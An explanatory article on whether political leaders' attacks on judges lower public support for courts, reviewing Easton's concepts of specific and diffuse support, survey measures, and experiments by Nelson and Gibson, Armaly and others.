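# How attacks by political leaders on judges affect public support for courts

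## What public support for courts is and how an attack might lower it

Public support for courts is the willingness of ordinary people to accept the authority of judges, including judges who decide against them. Political scientists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly through surveys about the United States Supreme Court. The subject has become more urgent because leaders in many democracies now respond to court defeats by attacking the judges. Donald Trump called a federal judge who had ruled against him a "so-called judge". In the Netherlands, the manifestos of Geert Wilders's Freedom Party have described judges as "left liberals in robes". Many lawyers and journalists fear that such language destroys the support that courts depend on. Researchers have begun to test whether it does, using experiments and polls, and their results are mixed.

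### Why courts need public support

A court can order a government to release a prisoner or drop a policy, but it has no army or treasury to enforce the order. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that the judiciary "has no influence over either the sword or the purse". Governments that would rather ignore a ruling usually comply anyway. *Populists before power* (Köker, Swalve and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to fear of the voters. Politicians who defy a court run the greatest political risk where citizens think highly of judges. If trust in judges falls, that risk falls too, even if the constitution stays the same.

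Judges consider whether the public will accept a ruling, so a court under steady attack may begin to decide more cases in its attackers' favour even before anyone openly defies it. Köker and colleagues expect central banks and independent regulatory agencies, which also restrain elected majorities, to be vulnerable in the same way.

All of this assumes that voters care enough about defiance to punish it. If a leader's own supporters approve of the defiance, high average trust in judges across the country may do little to protect a court.

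### Specific and diffuse support

Most of this research uses terms that the political scientist David Easton set out in a 1965 book and again in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support is satisfaction with what an institution is doing now. Surveys usually measure it by asking whether people approve of how a court is doing its job. Diffuse support, which researchers also call legitimacy, is the willingness to keep a court's powers and independence intact even when one dislikes its rulings. Easton described it as "a reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will" that helps people tolerate decisions they think harmful. Someone who believes the Supreme Court got abortion badly wrong but would still oppose any plan to strip its powers has low specific support and high diffuse support.

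Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, compare diffuse support to the loyalty of a sports fan, which survives defeats and even bad seasons but can give way when losing becomes routine. Easton expected the two kinds of support to be independent in the short run, but he also thought that long discontent "may gradually erode even the strongest underlying bonds of attachment", and that a sudden shock could occasionally do the same.

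An attack is more serious if it lowers diffuse support as well as approval, because people then become more willing to let a leader ignore the court or remake it. Courts can withstand a fall in approval alone, which happens after many controversial rulings.

### How surveys measure diffuse support

Researchers do not ask people whether a court is legitimate. They ask how people feel about weakening it. Gibson, in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?*, used three statements, each with five possible answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree":

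- If the Supreme Court began making many decisions that most people dislike, it might be better to abolish it.
- Justices who "consistently make unpopular decisions" should lose their seats.
- The Court "ought to be made less independent" so that it pays more attention to what people want.

Disagreement counts as support for the Court, and the combined score runs from 0 to 1. Take an invented respondent who answers the questions, hears a leader she admires call the justices corrupt, and then answers again. With equal steps between the five answers, her scores might look like this:

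| Proposal | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Court | Strongly disagree (1.00) | Disagree (0.75) |
| Remove unpopular justices | Disagree (0.75) | Neither (0.50) |
| Make the Court less independent | Disagree (0.75) | Neither (0.50) |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.58 |

A drop of 0.25 is very large. In Gibson's national survey of February 2023, the average score was 0.55, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 0.24. The respondent has gone from firmly defending the Court to supporting it about as much as the average American. Davis and Hitt used six such questions and found that the average among Democrats fell by 0.07 between May and June 2022, when the Court issued *Dobbs*, the ruling that ended the constitutional right to abortion. Large individual changes can also have little effect on an average. If one listener in ten reacted as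 strongly as the invented respondent and nobody else changed their answers, the average would fall by only 0.025, which could easily go undetected in a survey of ordinary size.

Her two scores do not show that the attack caused the change, because she may also have read about an unwelcome ruling in between. Much of the research therefore relies on survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign some people to read the attack and others to read something else.

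In *Has Trump Trumped the Courts?*, Nelson and Gibson (2018) put similar statements to Americans in August 2017, after each respondent had read some criticism of the Court. Only 13.3 percent were open to abolishing it, and 57.0 percent rejected the idea. When asked whether the country needs stronger means of controlling the Court, 28.2 percent agreed and 37.5 percent disagreed. The remaining third or so had no firm view, and they may be easier to sway than committed defenders or opponents.

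Not everyone accepts these questions as the right measure. The six-question version includes the statement that the Court "gets too mixed up in politics", and a person could agree with that but oppose any change to the Court's powers. Some surveys ask about confidence instead, but *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court* (Gibson, Caldeira and Spence, 2003) found that the answers mix short-term with long-term judgments. Bartels and Kramon (2024) treat trust and confidence as forms of specific support and ask instead how much power people want the Court to have. Outside the United States, most researchers have used trust, confidence or perceived fairness, as Juzgenbayev (2025) points out in *Framing the Judiciary*, so a finding from one country often has no exact counterpart in another.

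### Criticism, attacks and court-curbing

Suppose a constitutional court strikes down a tax law. If the finance minister says that the judges misread the constitution and promises a redrafted law, the minister is disagreeing with a ruling. Saying that the presiding judge voted that way to help the opposition is an attack on a judge. Saying that the court exists to protect the rich from the people is an attack on the institution. If the government then adds seats to the court and fills them with allies, that is court-curbing, an action that reduces a court's power or independence.

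Leaders who are not populists also try to curb courts. Franklin Roosevelt proposed enlarging the Supreme Court from nine justices to fifteen after it obstructed the New Deal, and François Mitterrand's government proposed to curtail France's Constitutional Council in 1981. Some governments go much further. In Hungary, the Fidesz party replaced the constitution after winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, and appointed seven of the fifteen Constitutional Court judges within eighteen months.

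There is a good case for letting elected leaders criticise judges. Constitutional courts overturn laws passed by elected parliaments, often on questions where reasonable people differ. Voters can hardly hold these courts to account if politicians may not point out their mistakes. Köker and colleagues accept this, and add that criticism with proposals for improvement can reaffirm a court's importance.

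Evidence also supports some unflattering claims about courts. Davis and Hitt show that in 2024 the justices' voting records divided cleanly by the party of the president who had nominated them, unlike in 1964, 1984 or 2004. They list recent rulings in which the justices split along that line, including those on homelessness, gun accessories and presidential immunity, but note that the Court also decides many cases unanimously. A politician who mentions this pattern is giving voters accurate information, so a resulting fall in support is not obviously unfair to the Court.

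Scholars have proposed ways to tell an attack on judges from legitimate criticism. The legal scholar Charles Geyh, whom Nelson and Gibson quote, observed that presidents have always disagreed with rulings. He thought Trump's remarks were different because Trump challenged the courts' role "without any reference to applicable law", and his only proof that judges had exceeded their powers was that they had blocked an order. For Köker and colleagues, criticism of a decision is legitimate if it concerns the decision's substance, and criticism of a judge is fair if the judge appears to have broken professional norms. Criticism becomes an attack when the speaker generalises from the case to the whole system. They also mention "malicious intent", but this is a poor test in practice because nobody can observe it.

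In the U.S. Supreme Court's *2024 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2024), Chief Justice John Roberts tried to distinguish legitimate criticism of courts from illegitimate attacks. According to Axios' *Chief Justice Roberts rails against "illegitimate" attacks on judges* (2025), he accepted that officials have a right to criticise courts but condemned violence, intimidation, disinformation and threats to defy judgments. He counted allegations of bias without a "credible basis" as intimidation. The journalist Chris Geidner objected, in Law Dork's *John Roberts attacks court criticism that he decides lacks a "credible basis"*, that this grouped broad criticism of the Court with violence and left Roberts to decide which criticism was credible. The objection has force. A workable distinction has to rest on what the speaker says, and an attack in that sense is a statement that denies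 the good faith or rightful authority of judges. A politely worded insinuation can therefore be an attack, even though harsh criticism of a judgment's reasoning may not be.

### From one ruling to a failed system

Single insults probably matter less than campaigns. Köker and colleagues use the term "delegitimization" for verbal attacks that continue over a long period and tie each complaint to a larger story that the courts have failed and need drastic change. The complaint needs a concrete target, which may be a ruling, a judge, or some feature of the court system, because "the judiciary" is too abstract to resent.

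In 2021, Slovakia's Constitutional Court rejected a petition for a referendum on early elections. The opposition leader Peter Pellegrini went beyond the legal question and said that the decision denied citizens a fundamental democratic right and lacked "a democratic spirit". He thus treated a ruling about one referendum as evidence about whom the court serves. In the Netherlands, a 2010 survey found that almost a third of incoming judges felt close to the left-liberal party D66, compared with about 6 percent of the population. The Freedom Party attacked judges in repeated debates by using this figure as evidence that they decide cases by party, which the survey does not show.

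Parties can benefit from such a story whether they win or lose in court. Estonia's far-right EKRE party has brought several cases with little chance of success to the Supreme Court, and after defeats its members of parliament called the court "totally biased". The far-right Alternative for Germany tried to present an annual dinner between the government and the constitutional court's judges as a conspiracy against the party, then celebrated when the court ruled in its favour. These tactics don't require a parliamentary majority, so they suit parties in opposition. Parties in government keep using them to justify changes to the courts, as Poland's did with a billboard campaign that portrayed judges as corrupt.

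*Populists before power* explains how these campaigns fit together but does not measure their effect on public opinion. It describes such rhetoric as a highly effective way to shape opinion that takes few resources, and cites German research in which supporters of the Alternative for Germany had much lower support for the Constitutional Court. The same pattern would appear if people who already distrusted judges were moving to the party. Köker and colleagues leave open how fast attacks erode trust and how long the effect lasts.

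### How an attack could work

Most people know little about what courts do. Judges explain their decisions in long written opinions, and those who want to look neutral tend not to answer critics, while politicians give speeches and buy advertisements. An attack can therefore serve as an elite cue, a signal from a prominent person or party that people use to form an opinion on an unfamiliar subject. Listeners who trust the leader can conclude that the court is behaving badly without following the legal argument.

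An attack can also change what people believe about how judges reach decisions. Nelson and Gibson distinguish "principled" judging, in which judges sincerely follow their own convictions, from "politicized" judging, in which they bargain and manoeuvre like party politicians. Earlier research suggests that Americans accept principled judging even when the convictions are ideological, but withdraw support when they suspect politicized judging. By that reasoning, the charge that justices are only "politicians in robes" should do more harm than the charge that they misread the law, and people could believe the first charge without changing their minds about any ruling.

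An attack can also lower support through partisan identity, a route that requires no new belief about judging. When a party leader denounces a court, supporters learn which side the court is on. Juzgenbayev describes American experiments in which people accepted a ruling more readily, and thought the Court more legitimate, when they learned that justices of their own party had made it. In practice the routes overlap. Davis and Hitt estimate that almost three-quarters of the gap in diffuse support between Republicans and Democrats operates through other attitudes on which the parties differ, such as approval of the Court's work and cynicism about the justices' motives.

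### How an attack could fail

The effect of an attack may also depend on source credibility, which is how trustworthy and knowledgeable listeners think the speaker is. A politician who has just lost a case has an obvious motive to complain, which may make the criticism less credible. In a 2017 experiment, the charge that Supreme Court justices were politicians harmed the Court more when it came from law professors than when it came from Trump.

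An attack may also raise support for a court among people who detest the leader. They can take the leader's anger as a sign that the court is doing its job, and defend it more strongly. In an evenly divided country, the gains and losses could cancel out, leaving average support unchanged even though people had reacted.

Attacks may also have little effect on people whose opinions have already settled. By late 2024, Democrats' diffuse support for the Supreme Court seemed to Davis and Hitt to be as low as it could go, so a further attack could do little to reduce it. Committed admirers of the courts may discount the attacks they hear.

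Many people never hear a leader's attack on judges, but a survey experiment shows it to every participant assigned to read it. Gibson notes the same weakness in experiments about rulings. It would lead researchers to overstate the effect of a single speech. Real campaigns, however, repeat the message for years, so an experiment with one short text could understate their effect.

### Positivity theory and its rival

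How much an attack can lower diffuse support depends on what sustains that support, and scholars disagree about that. According to positivity theory, as Gibson and Caldeira describe it in *Confirmation politics and the legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court*, people's existing loyalty to the institution shapes how they judge its decisions and the events around it. Robes, ceremony and the grand courthouse remind people that courts are different from legislatures. The theory also holds that people who learn about the Court learn to value the rule of law, and that this commitment restores the loyalty that an unpopular ruling erodes.

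For a long time the evidence supported this view. A post on the legal blog Volokh Conspiracy reports that support for the Supreme Court hardly changed over some 25 years, and that its legitimacy rose slightly around the time it settled the 2000 presidential election in *Bush v. Gore*. In an October 2023 experiment that also supports this view, Gibson asked 1,200 Americans to imagine a new ruling that either legalised or outlawed nearly all abortions, and measured their views before and after. People who got the ruling they opposed became less satisfied with the Court's performance and policies, but their diffuse support changed no more than that of people who got the ruling they wanted.

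The rival view is that support depends on agreement with rulings. In a 2013 study, Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston argued that people compare the Court's decisions with their own ideology and adjust their loyalty to match. Davis and Hitt think this change is slower and more partisan. There were few differences between the parties from 2012 to 2016, but by September 2020 Democrats scored 0.11 below Republicans on the scale from 0 to 1, and by May 2022, after the draft of *Dobbs* leaked, they had fallen another 0.13. Davis and Hitt argue that years of losing can undo a lifelong attachment to the Court, and that experiments like Gibson's don't test this because no one should expect one imaginary ruling to have that effect.

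Both sides agree that the parties are moving apart, but they disagree about why. In Gibson's own surveys, the correlation between party and diffuse support rose from 0.07 in 2020 to 0.24 in 2022 and was still 0.23 in 2023. Gibson finds that party has no separate effect once the analysis accounts for other attitudes, including views on abortion and *Dobbs*. Davis and Hitt answer that party shapes those attitudes, so controlling for them hides much of party's influence.

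Neither theory fits all the evidence. If support followed agreement, Republicans' support for the Court should have risen after *Dobbs*, but Davis and Hitt found no rise that summer, and support fell at least somewhat among most of their panelists in both parties between May 2022 and April 2024. Positivity theory has a problem too, because the democratic values that should protect the Court seem to do so least well among the people it has angered most. Gibson found that these values explained 42 percent of the variation in diffuse support among people who strongly approved of *Dobbs*, but only 19 percent among those who strongly disapproved.

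Attacks should have different effects under the two theories. If positivity theory is right, a leader who complains about one ruling should do little harm, while the claim that judges are no different from other politicians should do more. If support follows rulings, a leader's followers may already resent the decision, and the attack matters mainly because it informs people who had missed the decision. This would make polls hard to interpret, because leaders usually attack courts just after losing in them, and the ruling alone may have caused a drop in support in the following weeks.

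## The 2017 experiment on criticism by President Trump and by law professors

In the summer of 2017, Nelson and Gibson tested whether criticism of the Supreme Court lowers its legitimacy, and whether the effect depends on who the critic is and what the critic says. Their study was the first to use a national sample to test how the accusation that justices are politicians changes support for the Court. Support fell most among people who read the accusation attributed to law professors, although Nelson and Gibson had expected it to do the most harm when it came from Trump.

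### Design and results

The participants belonged to The American Panel Survey, a random sample of Americans whom Washington University in St. Louis interviewed repeatedly. In June 2017, the researchers measured the participants' baseline diffuse support for the Court with three questions about abolishing it, making it less independent and controlling it more strongly. In August, they randomly divided the panel into four groups, gave each group a short text to read, and asked the same questions again.

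Half of the respondents read about criticism from President Trump, and half read about criticism from "a bipartisan group of distinguished law professors", who served as a comparison. Within each half, some people read a political charge, that the justices are "really nothing more than politicians in robes". The others read a legal charge, that the justices "too often do not follow what the Constitution says". This two-by-two design allowed Nelson and Gibson to measure the effect of the charge separately for each speaker.

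The researchers averaged each person's three answers from August and subtracted the average from June, so a negative number means that support fell. The analysis covered 2,111 people. The last column of the table shows the change after the political charge minus the change after the legal one.

| Speaker | Political charge | Legal charge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law professors | −0.32 | −0.03 | −0.29 |
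| President Trump | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.04 |

Support fell by 0.29 more when professors made the political charge than when they made the legal one. When Trump made the political charge, support fell by 0.04 less than when he made the legal one, a difference that could be due to chance. The two effects differ by 0.33.

Nelson and Gibson tested the effect of the charge for each speaker but did not report a test of the difference between the two effects. They needed one, because a clear effect for one speaker and an unclear effect for the other do not show that the effects differ. A rough calculation from their published figures gives the difference a standard error of about 0.13, and the difference is about 2.6 times that. If the two effects were equal, chance would produce a difference that large in about one in a hundred experiments.

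If the researchers numbered the five possible answers from one to five, a fall of 0.32 equals 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as Democrats' support fell around the *Dobbs* ruling. That is a large effect for one short text, and some of it may have worn off within days.

### Why the result was a surprise

Earlier research had linked lower support to suspicions that judges act politically, which is what the political charge alleges. Frost's *Nelson, Gibson and Fontana on the public's support for the Supreme Court* describes a 2007 study, co-written by Gibson, in which support dipped during confirmation hearings because interest groups' advertisements made the Court look like "just another political institution". Trump had called the courts "so political", and Nelson and Gibson predicted that support would be lowest among people who read the political charge from him. But support fell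 less in that group than in any other except the one that read the professors' legal charge.

Nelson and Gibson thought the most likely explanation was that Trump criticised courts so often that Americans had come to treat his complaints as "cheap talk". People hear from law professors less often, and the professors were judging a matter within their expertise. Nelson and Gibson also reported that the pattern held when they analysed Republicans and Democrats separately. This counts against the idea that Republicans followed Trump while Democrats rallied to the Court and cancelled out the effect.

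The law professors differed from Trump in more than expertise. They were a group, they came from both parties, and they had not recently lost a case. A bipartisan group of retired senators might have done similar damage without any special knowledge of law. An experiment would have to vary these features one at a time to show which mattered.

### No group without criticism

All four groups read some criticism of the Court, so the experiment cannot show how support would have changed between June and August without it. Nelson and Gibson wrote that they need not worry about trends affecting everyone equally, because they had assigned the texts at random. That is correct for comparisons between the groups, since such a trend would not change the differences between them. But it could have affected the size of the fall within each group.

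Suppose that support would have fallen by 0.10 that summer anyway, perhaps because of an unpopular ruling, or that it would have risen by 0.05. The same results would then mean quite different things:

| Text | Effect if support would otherwise have stayed level | Effect if it would have fallen by 0.10 | Effect if it would have risen by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors, political | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.37 |
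| Professors, legal | −0.03 | +0.07 | −0.08 |
| Trump, political | −0.07 | +0.03 | −0.12 |
| Trump, legal | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.16 |

The professors' political charge does harm in every column, while Trump's criticism does either moderate harm or almost none, depending on an unknown trend. Nelson and Gibson therefore overstated their results when they wrote that both types of criticism lowered support. Their conclusion that Trump's criticisms "are not associated with change in support" is also too strong, because they showed only that his two criticisms had similar effects, and both could have been harmful. *Return of the Justice* (2025), a later study of messages from the justices themselves, avoided this problem by including a control group.

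Repeated interviews with one sample of Americans during the second half of Barack Obama's presidency showed no meaningful change in their support for courts. This is some evidence that support is usually stable, but the interviews took place before Trump's attacks, so they are a poor guide to the summer of 2017.

### One-tailed tests

The researchers reported one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one direction and so produce p-values half as large as the usual two-tailed tests. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the texts really had the same effect. For both speakers together, support fell by 0.19 after the political charge and 0.08 after the legal charge, and the one-tailed p-value for the difference was 0.04. The two-tailed value is 0.08, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. For the professors alone, the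 one-tailed value was below 0.001, so the two-tailed value is also well below 0.05.

One-tailed tests make sense when researchers have predicted the direction of a difference. In Trump's case, they predicted that the political charge would do more harm than the legal one, but it did slightly less. A test in the predicted direction would have given a p-value of about 0.69 instead of the reported 0.31. Neither value is close to significant, so the conclusion stands, but it is imprecise. By the same rough calculation as before, the results are compatible with Trump's political charge doing anywhere from 0.13 more harm than his legal charge to 0.21 less.

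The evidence for a difference between speakers is also weaker than summaries of the study suggest. With both charges combined, the difference between Trump and the professors had a one-tailed p-value just under 0.11. The experiment gives good evidence that professors reduce support more than Trump does when they call the justices politicians, but no such evidence for the legal charge, after which support fell slightly more in Trump's group.

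### Credible critics do more damage

Nelson and Gibson (2019), in *How does hyperpoliticized rhetoric affect the US Supreme court's legitimacy?*, again compared attacks by Trump and by distinguished law professors in a national survey experiment. Criticism from either source lowered the Court's legitimacy only among people who thought that source credible. These people were also more likely to agree with the criticism. Williams and Christiani (2023), in *Are You Talking to Me?*, describe the fall as limited to people with high confidence in the speaker.

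This explains the earlier result better than the idea of cheap talk does. The 2019 analysis found that Trump's criticism still affected people who believed him, whereas frequent repetition should have made it stale for everyone. Nelson and Gibson concluded that Trump posed only a limited threat to the Court, since most Americans distrusted him, and that a more credible critic using similar attacks "could do considerable damage". Such a critic could come from inside or outside government, and could in principle be an AI system, if people came to trust AI systems on such matters.

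The reassuring half of that conclusion depends on the national average. Trust in a president closely follows party lines. In Morning Consult polling, 74 percent of Republican voters had confidence in the presidency after the 2020 election, a figure that had held steady since 2018. Among Democrats, it had been 16 percent in 2018. The question was about the office, so it is only a rough guide to trust in Trump, and people can trust a president in general but discount his complaints about judges. Even so, a president with this much support in his own party has a large audience that finds him credible.

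Suppose 40 percent of the public trust the president, each of them loses 0.30 of support for the Court after an attack, and nobody else changes their mind. The national average would fall by only 0.12, but if the people who trust the president all belong to his party, the loss would be concentrated among the voters whom his allies in Congress most need to please. Armaly (2018), who studied partisan attacks on the Court and praise of it, similarly found that how well an attack worked depended mainly on people's feelings about the politician, and that Trump could undermine the Court's reputation among his existing supporters.

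This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 report that the results were the same in both parties. If Republicans trusted Trump, his criticism should have lowered their support. Both of his charges may have lowered it by a similar amount, in which case comparing one with the other would not reveal the drop. Or many Republicans may not have considered him credible about courts.

### Does credibility cause the damage?

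Researchers can randomly assign which speaker people hear, but not how much they trust that speaker, which depends on their own history. People who find Trump credible differ from others in party, news habits and many other ways, and any of these differences could make them more willing to turn against the Court.

People can also find a speaker credible because they agree with what the speaker says. Braman's *Assessing the Credibility of Constitutional Experts* reports experiments from 2016 and 2017 in which people read invented news articles about government plans, along with experts' views on whether the plans were constitutional. In the 2017 version, Trump was considering an order to withhold federal money from "sanctuary cities", which decline to report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities. The probability of calling the experts credible was 0.56 among people whose policy preferences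 matched the experts' conclusion and 0.43 among people whose preferences did not. Braman assigned the experts' conclusions at random, so the difference shows that people gave more credit to experts whose conclusions they liked. Similarly, someone already unhappy with the justices might decide that a professor who calls them politicians must know the subject. Asking about credibility before people read the criticism would reduce this problem, but people who trust a speaker would still differ in other ways from those who do not.

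A stronger test is to vary credibility itself, as Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022) did in *When Do Sources Persuade?* They invented a news outlet and described it to some people as a prizewinner with high standards and to others as a serious violator of basic standards. The bad description lowered trust in the outlet by about half a point on a five-point scale. Higher credibility made opinion articles somewhat more persuasive on gun control and tariffs, mostly when they took the conservative side, but made no difference on a less partisan question about subsidies for workers on reduced hours. This suggests that raising a critic's credibility may not always increase the damage to support for courts. The result does not overturn the 2019 finding, however, because, as Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess note, the evidence for source effects is much stronger when the source is a politician.

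### A mild text and a familiar critic

The law professor David Fontana accepted that the 2017 experiment was sound on its own terms but doubted that it applied to real attacks. In his published reply, *How Do People Think About the Supreme Court When They Care?* (2018), he pointed out that the text about Trump mentioned only "a recent speech" on the role of the Court, with no policy at stake. After a judge in Seattle blocked his travel ban in February 2017, Trump tweeted that the judge had "put our country in such peril" and that people should blame him and the courts "if something happens". Fontana argued that people find it easy to endorse judicial independence when surveyed in a calm moment but might answer differently in the hours after a terrorist attack.

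Using the same invented wording for both speakers made the comparison fair but removed much of what distinguishes Trump's attacks. The survey also measured support for the Supreme Court, while Trump had mostly attacked individual lower-court judges. Fontana shows that the experiment did not test the most dangerous situation, but he does not show that a harsher text would have done more harm. Harsh language could put off as many people as it persuades. Researchers have since run experiments with Trump's real tweets.

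Each participant read only one text and answered immediately afterward. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about repeated attacks, and without a later survey it can't show whether the professors' effect lasted. *Return of the Justice* included a follow-up survey five to nine days after its messages and still found effects.

Another possible reason that Trump's criticism had almost no effect is that his earlier attacks had already lowered support for the courts. Before the June baseline, he had attacked Judge Gonzalo Curiel, the Seattle judge James Robart and the federal appeals court for the western states, all with heavy news coverage. In that case, the baseline already included the drop, and a reminder in August would have added little. But the experiment would also have found almost no effect if nobody had ever taken Trump's attacks seriously. Distinguishing between these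 explanations would require measurements of the same people from before his first attacks in 2016.

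## Experiments with politicians' own words and judges' replies

Every participant in Nelson and Gibson's 2017 experiment read some criticism, so the experiment could not show how people would have answered without it. The political scientist Miles Armaly had already run two experiments that included a group who read no criticism. One tested criticism from Hillary Clinton while she was running for president in 2016, and the other tested criticism from Trump just after he won the election. Armaly reports in *Influence of Politicians on Public Support for the Judiciary* that criticism from either politician lowered support for the Supreme Court among people who liked that politician and raised it among people who strongly disliked them.

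### Criticism from Clinton and Trump

Armaly's participants first rated seven statements about the Court on a five-point scale. Some statements proposed weakening it, for instance by making it less independent. Others were complaints, such as that the Court "favors some groups more than others". The control group then answered questions about their age, income and education, and rated the same statements again. The other participants read that either Clinton or Trump had made "some controversial remarks" about the Court in a speech to supporters. They then rated the seven statements again, this time presented as the politician's remarks. Armaly had taken these remarks from the survey questions, so they were not real quotations.

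He subtracted each person's first average from the second and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. He also asked people how warmly they felt toward the politician, from 0 to 100. He preferred this question to one about party because many Democrats disliked Clinton in 2016 and many Republicans disliked Trump. The control group's answers barely changed. Among people who read the criticism, the change depended on how they felt about the critic:

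| Support for the Court | Warmth toward Clinton | Warmth toward Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 0 to 30 | 0 to 20 |
| Did not clearly change | 30 to 55 | 20 to 50 |
| Fell | 55 to 100 | 50 to 100 |

The change in support among people who felt warmest toward Trump differed by 0.64 from the change among those who felt coldest toward him. For Clinton, the difference was 0.93. These are large effects. Even if Trump's admirers accounted for only half of the 0.64, their support would have fallen by 0.32, more than four times the drop among Democrats around the *Dobbs* ruling.

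One sentence about a speech is unlikely to have done that much lasting damage. Part of the effect probably comes from how Armaly asked the questions. The control group said whether they agreed that the Court should be less independent, while the others said whether they agreed with Clinton that it should be. Clinton's supporters might have said yes to support her, and her opponents might have said no to oppose her, without either group reconsidering the Court. Asking the questions again at the end without a politician's name would have shown how much of the change was real. The experiments are good evidence of whose views change and in which direction, but much weaker evidence of the size of the change.

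Armaly also tested whether people's support changed because they learned about the Court's ideology from the criticism. Many Americans don't know whether the Court leans left or right. If a liberal politician denounces it, a listener could reasonably infer that the Court is conservative and adjust her support to match her own politics. Armaly thought this would be much less worrying than people copying a politician they like. He asked participants to place themselves and the Court on a five-point ideological scale before and after the criticism, and measured the distance between the two. For example, someone at 2 who first put the Court at 5 and later at 3 had gone from three steps away to one.

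In the chapter, he reports that such shifts had no significant effect on support. Armaly (2018), in *Why an attack on the Supreme Court by Donald Trump*, reports a slightly different result: people in the Trump experiment who came to see the Court as further from their own views did lower their support. In both accounts, feelings about the politician mattered more than these shifts.

### How an average can hide opposite changes

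Opposite reactions like these can cancel out in a national average. Imagine 1,000 people who all start with a support score of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then hear a leader attack the courts:

| Feeling about the leader | People | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 450 | 0.60 | 0.68 | +0.08 |
| Indifferent | 150 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Like | 400 | 0.60 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
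| Everyone | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The 450 opponents gain 36 points in total (450 × 0.08) and the 400 admirers lose 36 (400 × 0.09), so the average does not change. A pollster who looked only at the average would conclude that the attack had no effect, although 85 percent of the public had changed their views and a gap of 0.17 had opened between the two groups.

An average near zero can also mean that nobody reacted. To tell which, researchers must measure people's feelings about the leader before the attack, then estimate its effect on supporters and opponents separately. This requires large samples. In a survey of 1,000 people, the estimate for one party rests on only a few hundred answers, and chance can easily hide a moderate change.

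### Trump's real tweets

Other researchers have used attacks that Trump really wrote. One survey experiment used his tweet attacking James Robart, the Seattle judge who had blocked the travel ban, and then asked people about the Supreme Court. The tweet changed their specific support for the Court but not their diffuse support. The change depended on how committed they already were to democratic values.

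The tweet did not name Robart or give his position, so most readers probably took it as a complaint about judges in general. Those who recognised the episode had little reason to hold it against the Supreme Court, so any effect would have been smaller. With that reservation, the result is reassuring, because courts can withstand a fall in approval alone.

In 2019, Shaun Bowler, Miguel Carreras and Jennifer Merolla asked the broader question of whether Trump's tweets weaken people's attachment to democracy. *Donald Trump's tweets attacking the media, Congress, and the courts often backfired* (Dolan, 2022) reports that they randomly divided 1,000 Americans into four groups and had each group read one tweet. One tweet attacked the media, one attacked Congress and one attacked the courts. In the tweet about the courts, Trump complained of "Judicial Activism and Interference by the 9th Circuit",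 the federal appeals court for the western states. The control group read a tweet in which he mocked Arnold Schwarzenegger's television ratings. This was a sensible control because every group read something rude by Trump and only his target differed.

None of the attacks changed how many people agreed that democracy is better than any other form of government. The attacks lowered support for strong leaders among Democrats but not among Republicans. The tweet about the media also made Democrats more opposed to letting a president take away a news outlet's licence.

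A few results suggested harm. Independents who read the tweet attacking Congress became more willing to let the president disregard Congress and the courts. Republicans who read the tweet attacking the media became more willing to let him disregard Congress. Democrats mostly became less willing. The greater willingness to let the president disregard the courts therefore came from the tweet about Congress, not the one about the Ninth Circuit.

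As in the 2017 experiment, earlier attacks may already have affected participants. Carreras thought Trump's rhetoric had probably weakened Republicans' commitment to democratic norms before the experiment began. The sample was also small for detecting a change among Republicans. About 250 people read each tweet. If a third of them were Republicans, each group in a comparison had about 80. If their answers varied as much as answers about the Court's legitimacy usually do, chance alone could produce a difference of 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect on Republicans as large as the *Dobbs* ruling's effect on Democrats.

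Another experiment with Trump's tweets did find an effect on his supporters' views. Dolan (2023), in *Trump's norm-violating tweets erode support for political inclusiveness and equality*, reports that they became less supportive of inclusiveness and political equality, while people who disapproved of Trump may have become more supportive of the rule of law. His opponents reacted in much the same way in both studies. The results for his supporters are less consistent and may depend on which democratic values the researchers ask about.

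### Fights over nominees and vacancies

Politicians also talk about courts when they fill seats on them. In *How Political Contestation Over Judicial Nominations Polarizes Americans' Attitudes*, Rogowski and Stone (2019) report a conjoint experiment from the first days of Trump's presidency in January 2017, when a Supreme Court seat was empty because Senate Republicans had refused to consider Barack Obama's nominee, Merrick Garland. Respondents judged profiles of possible nominees. Each feature of a profile varied randomly and independently of the others, which lets researchers estimate how much each one affected people's judgments.

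In their experiment, Rogowski and Stone included political rhetoric that they attributed to Trump and to Senate Democrats. The rhetoric substantially widened the gap between the parties, both in their opinions of the nominee and in how legitimate they thought the Court was, as Republicans became more favourable and Democrats less so. Further analysis suggests that the rhetoric worked by changing people's beliefs about whether the nominee would be impartial.

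This result challenges positivity theory more than a drop in approval would, because politicians' remarks about one nominee changed people's views of the whole institution. It also shows that rhetoric can divide the public over a court even if nobody attacks it, since a president who praises a nominee also tells the other party's voters whose nominee it is.

Winners don't always become more supportive, however. LSE's *When the Senate plays politics with Supreme Court vacancies* (2022) describes an experiment in which people read a news story about vacancies on the Court that featured either Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, or Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Democrats who read about McConnell supported the Court less than they had before, and less than Democrats who read about Ginsburg. Republicans' support did not change, so average support would have fallen.

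### "Bush judges" and "Clinton judges"

In November 2018, Trump dismissed a ruling against his administration as the work of an "Obama judge". Chief Justice Roberts responded that there are no "Obama judges or Trump judges, Bush judges or Clinton judges". The exchange prompted the law professor Bert Huang to test whether such labels affect what people believe about a ruling. In *Judicial Credibility*, Huang (2020) used two rulings on the Trump administration's attempt to cancel DACA, a programme that protects from deportation some immigrants who arrived as children. A George W. Bush appointee and a Bill Clinton appointee had both ruled that the cancellation was unlawful, for reasons similar enough that one summary fitted both.

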